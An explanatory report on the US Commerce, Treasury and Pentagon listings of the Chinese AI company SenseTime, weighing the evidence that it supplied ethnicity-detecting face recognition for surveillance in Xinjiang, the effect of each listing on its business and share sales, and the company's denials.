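| Entity List (Commerce) | 9 October 2019 | "Sense Time"; from June 2020, Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd. | Exporters need a licence to supply it with US goods, software or technology |
| NS-CMIC List (Treasury) | 10 December 2021 | SenseTime Group Limited | Americans may not buy or sell its publicly traded securities |
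| Chinese military companies (Pentagon) | 2 January 2025 | SenseTime Group, Inc. | The Pentagon may not buy from it, from 30 June 2026 |

### The Entity List, October 2019

The Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organizations to the Entity List through the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). They were Xinjiang's regional police authority, 18 local police bureaus, a police college and eight companies, including SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, Hikvision and Dahua. According to the rule, the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests, and the companies were "enabling" those activities.

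The bureau wrote that all 28 had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It did not say what SenseTime had supplied, to whom or when, and it did not mention Tangli or ethnicity detection. Lau wrote that the bureau had accused Chinese security agencies of using DeepID, SenseTime's face recognition technology, in the campaign, but the rule does not mention DeepID.

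A committee from several government departments decides who goes on the list. It must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Officials should therefore have had some facts about SenseTime, but they published none. The listing is evidence that they suspected the company, but it gives outsiders almost no help in judging whether they were right.

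#### What the listing covered

By default, the bureau refuses licences for most goods, software and technology covered by US export rules. Advanced chips are probably the most important of these for a company that trains neural networks. But the listing did not stop SenseTime from selling its own products or Americans from investing in it.

The original Entity List entry gave only the name "Sense Time" and an address in Beijing. A June 2020 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020), identified the company as Beijing Sensetime Technology Development and kept "Sense Time" as an alias. The same rule added NetPosa and SenseNets to the list, about two years after SenseTime sold its stake in SenseNets.

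Under both rules, an exporter needed a licence if a listed company was the buyer, a recipient or the final user. An American supplier could therefore still sell to another SenseTime subsidiary, as long as the Beijing company had none of these roles. The subsidiaries missing from the entry included Shenzhen SenseTime, which the Treasury later said had developed ethnicity detection.

SenseTime said it was "deeply disappointed" and was developing a code of ethics for AI, Lau reported. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began reviewing its joint project with the company, according to a Bloomberg report cited by WorldECR (2019), a trade journal on export controls.

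### The Treasury's finding, December 2021

The US Treasury was more specific in its press release *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse* (2021). It wrote that Shenzhen SenseTime had developed face recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with "a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs", and that in patent applications the subsidiary "has highlighted its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses, and masks".

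The Treasury did not identify the applications, but these details closely match the examples in the one SenseTime filed in July 2019. That application supports the Treasury's wording only in part:

- **A "particular focus" on Uyghurs.** One of the application's two suggested lists of ethnic labels supports this, since Uyghurs are the only minority it names. The other does not mention them.
- **An "ability" to identify Uyghurs wearing beards and sunglasses.** This wording suggests software that can see through a disguise. In the application's example, the beard and sunglasses are traits that the user searches for.
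- **That the subsidiary "has developed" the programs.** The application does not prove this. The Treasury may have had other evidence, but it cited only patent applications.

Citing press reports, the Treasury also wrote in the press release that the Integrated Joint Operations Platform's technology "looks exclusively for Uyghurs". This claim is doubtful because Human Rights Watch found that the platform covers everyone in Xinjiang.

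SenseTime could still qualify for the NS-CMIC List even if it disproved everything the Treasury wrote about ethnicity. The legal test was whether it owned or controlled a business that operates, or has operated, in China's surveillance technology sector. SenseTime sells video analysis to Chinese cities, so it would struggle to argue that it didn't meet that test.

The Treasury banned only trade in SenseTime's publicly traded securities, including funds and other products designed to give investors exposure to them. On the same day, it imposed broader sanctions on two senior Xinjiang officials, Shohrat Zakir and Erken Tuniyaz, freezing any US property they had and barring Americans from dealing with them.

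### The Hong Kong share sale

The Treasury acted on the day SenseTime was due to price its Hong Kong share offering. The company had planned to sell 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85 to HK$3.99 each, according to the trade publication Marketing-Interactive. The sale would have raised up to $767 million, well below the $2 billion estimated earlier in the year. SenseTime postponed the sale on 13 December and said it would refund investors.

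SenseTime then argued that the ban did not apply to the company whose shares it was selling. The Treasury had named SenseTime Group Limited, but the shares being sold were those of its parent company, SenseTime Group Inc., which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. SenseTime relaunched the offering within days, and the shares began trading on 30 December.

The argument has some merit because the Treasury banned trade in the securities "of the entity identified above", and that entity was not the one selling shares. But under that reading the ban would have had little or no practical effect, which the Treasury is unlikely to have intended. An American investor who relied on the difference between the two names would have taken a considerable legal risk.

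SenseTime already had American shareholders. Lau reported that the private equity firm Silver Lake held 3% and that the fund manager Fidelity and the chipmaker Qualcomm held smaller stakes. So Fidelity was still an investor two years after the Entity List decision, which had not required it to sell. Lau quoted no response from Fidelity to the new ban.

SenseTime could still raise money on the stock market after the ban. In December 2025 it arranged to sell another 1.75 billion shares at HK$1.80 each, according to its *Placing of New Class B Shares Under General Mandate* (2025). The sale would raise HK$3.15 billion before costs, though the share price was less than half the price in the original offering.

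### The Pentagon's list

The Department of Defense (2025) listed SenseTime Group, Inc. in a notice dated 2 January 2025, which the government published on 7 January. The notice gave no reasons for the listing. Some accounts date the listing to December 2024 instead.

The Department of Defense explained SenseTime's listing in its next list, the *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), published that June. It said SenseTime was "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies. It also said SenseTime contributed to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of linking civilian industry with the armed forces, because of an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It did not describe either affiliation or mention Xinjiang, police work or face recognition. It gave the same two reasons for listing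 the internet companies Alibaba and Baidu.

The January 2025 notice that added SenseTime to the Pentagon's list also removed Megvii, even though the public evidence of ethnicity detection is stronger against Megvii. The Pentagon was evidently not ranking companies by their role in the surveillance of Uyghurs, so its list should not count as further evidence of that role.

*New Year, Updated List* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, called the 1260H list primarily a "name and shame" list. The list has since gained more force, because the Pentagon may not buy goods, services or technology from listed companies from 30 June 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*. SenseTime probably sold little to the Pentagon.

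In January 2025, the affected companies disputed the label, and Tencent called its inclusion a mistake, according to TechNode's *US Defense Department adds Tencent, CATL, SenseTime, and CloudWalk to military list* (2025). A listed company can submit evidence and ask the Pentagon to reconsider, but SenseTime was still on the list in June 2026.

#### Which listings still stand?

The Pentagon's designation is the most recently confirmed of the three. The Commerce and Treasury listings are very probably still in effect too, since neither announcement set an end date. Removing a company from the Entity List also requires a unanimous committee vote, while adding one requires only a majority.

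The Pentagon's list could also close the gap that SenseTime relied on in 2021. A new law requires the president to report every two years on whether companies on the Pentagon's list qualify for the NS-CMIC List, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). The Pentagon's entry names SenseTime's Cayman Islands parent, so a future Treasury listing could name it too.

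### Human rights or trade rivalry?

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the 2019 decision would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*.

Others saw the blacklisting as part of a contest over technology. Elegant (2019) pointed out in *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist* that the announcement came days before trade talks between the two countries, amid growing American anxiety about Chinese AI. The Commerce Department said the decision was unrelated to the talks. SenseTime was then the world's most valuable AI start-up, at $7.5 billion. In 2021 it said it regretted being "caught in the middle of geopolitical disputes".

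The Chinese government makes a similar complaint about the Pentagon's list, saying that Washington uses national security as a pretext for containing Chinese companies, according to Cai (2026), *China accuses US of power abuse with expanded blacklist of Chinese firms*.

Trade rivalry alone does not explain the choice of targets. Most of the bodies listed in 2019 were police organisations, which do not compete with American companies, and the 2020 additions included a textile company in Aksu. The United States also named only SenseTime's Beijing company and left other subsidiaries free to buy American technology, which would have been unlikely if it were mainly trying to cripple SenseTime.

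But diplomacy does affect when the United States uses these lists. In June 2026 the Trump administration held back more than 100 Entity List additions that an official panel had already approved, including the AI company DeepSeek. It wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Diplomacy could also have influenced the timing in 2019.

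Uyghur advocacy groups, such as the World Uyghur Congress, have called for sanctions on companies that supply surveillance in Xinjiang. Their case does not depend on US motives, because a government that wants to hold back a foreign competitor can still be right about what that competitor sold. However, published evidence about SenseTime is lacking, and sincere concern for Uyghurs would not make up for that.

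### SenseTime's defence

SenseTime's denials have been broad. In 2020 it denied that its technology had ever been used unethically. In 2021 it said the Treasury's accusations reflected a "fundamental misperception" of the company.

SenseTime probably could not be certain about every use of its technology, because police have bought it through third parties. The claim also depends on what counts as unethical. The Chinese government regards its campaign in Xinjiang as lawful counter-terrorism, and a company that accepted this view could supply the police there and still deny any wrongdoing. "Misperception" is no more precise, because it does not identify which of the Treasury's statements was false.

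SenseTime's main positive step has been its work on ethics. Its *2024 Sustainability Report* has a section entitled "Upholding the Bottom Line of AI Ethics". Such policies may have changed how the company chooses customers and products, but they cannot show what it sold before adopting them, and the main allegations concern 2017 to 2019.

SenseTime's prospectus gives the number of cities using its software, but that number does not show whether any were in Xinjiang.

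Megvii gave a more specific answer in 2019. It told Elegant that projects in Xinjiang had produced about 1% of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. Lau reported that it also sent the Hong Kong stock exchange a 600-page document about its ties to the region, which it called "minimal". The revenue figures were Megvii's own, and they did not rule out that it had developed ethnicity detection. But in providing them, Megvii acknowledged that it had worked in Xinjiang and gave investigators a number to check.

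SenseTime's published replies to the US listings include no comparable figure for Xinjiang, no list of customers there, no independent audit of past sales and no outside review of the labels its software could produce. Some of this information may be confidential, especially where the customer is a police force, but SenseTime could let an independent auditor examine the contracts and old versions of the software, and publish the conclusions without naming customers.
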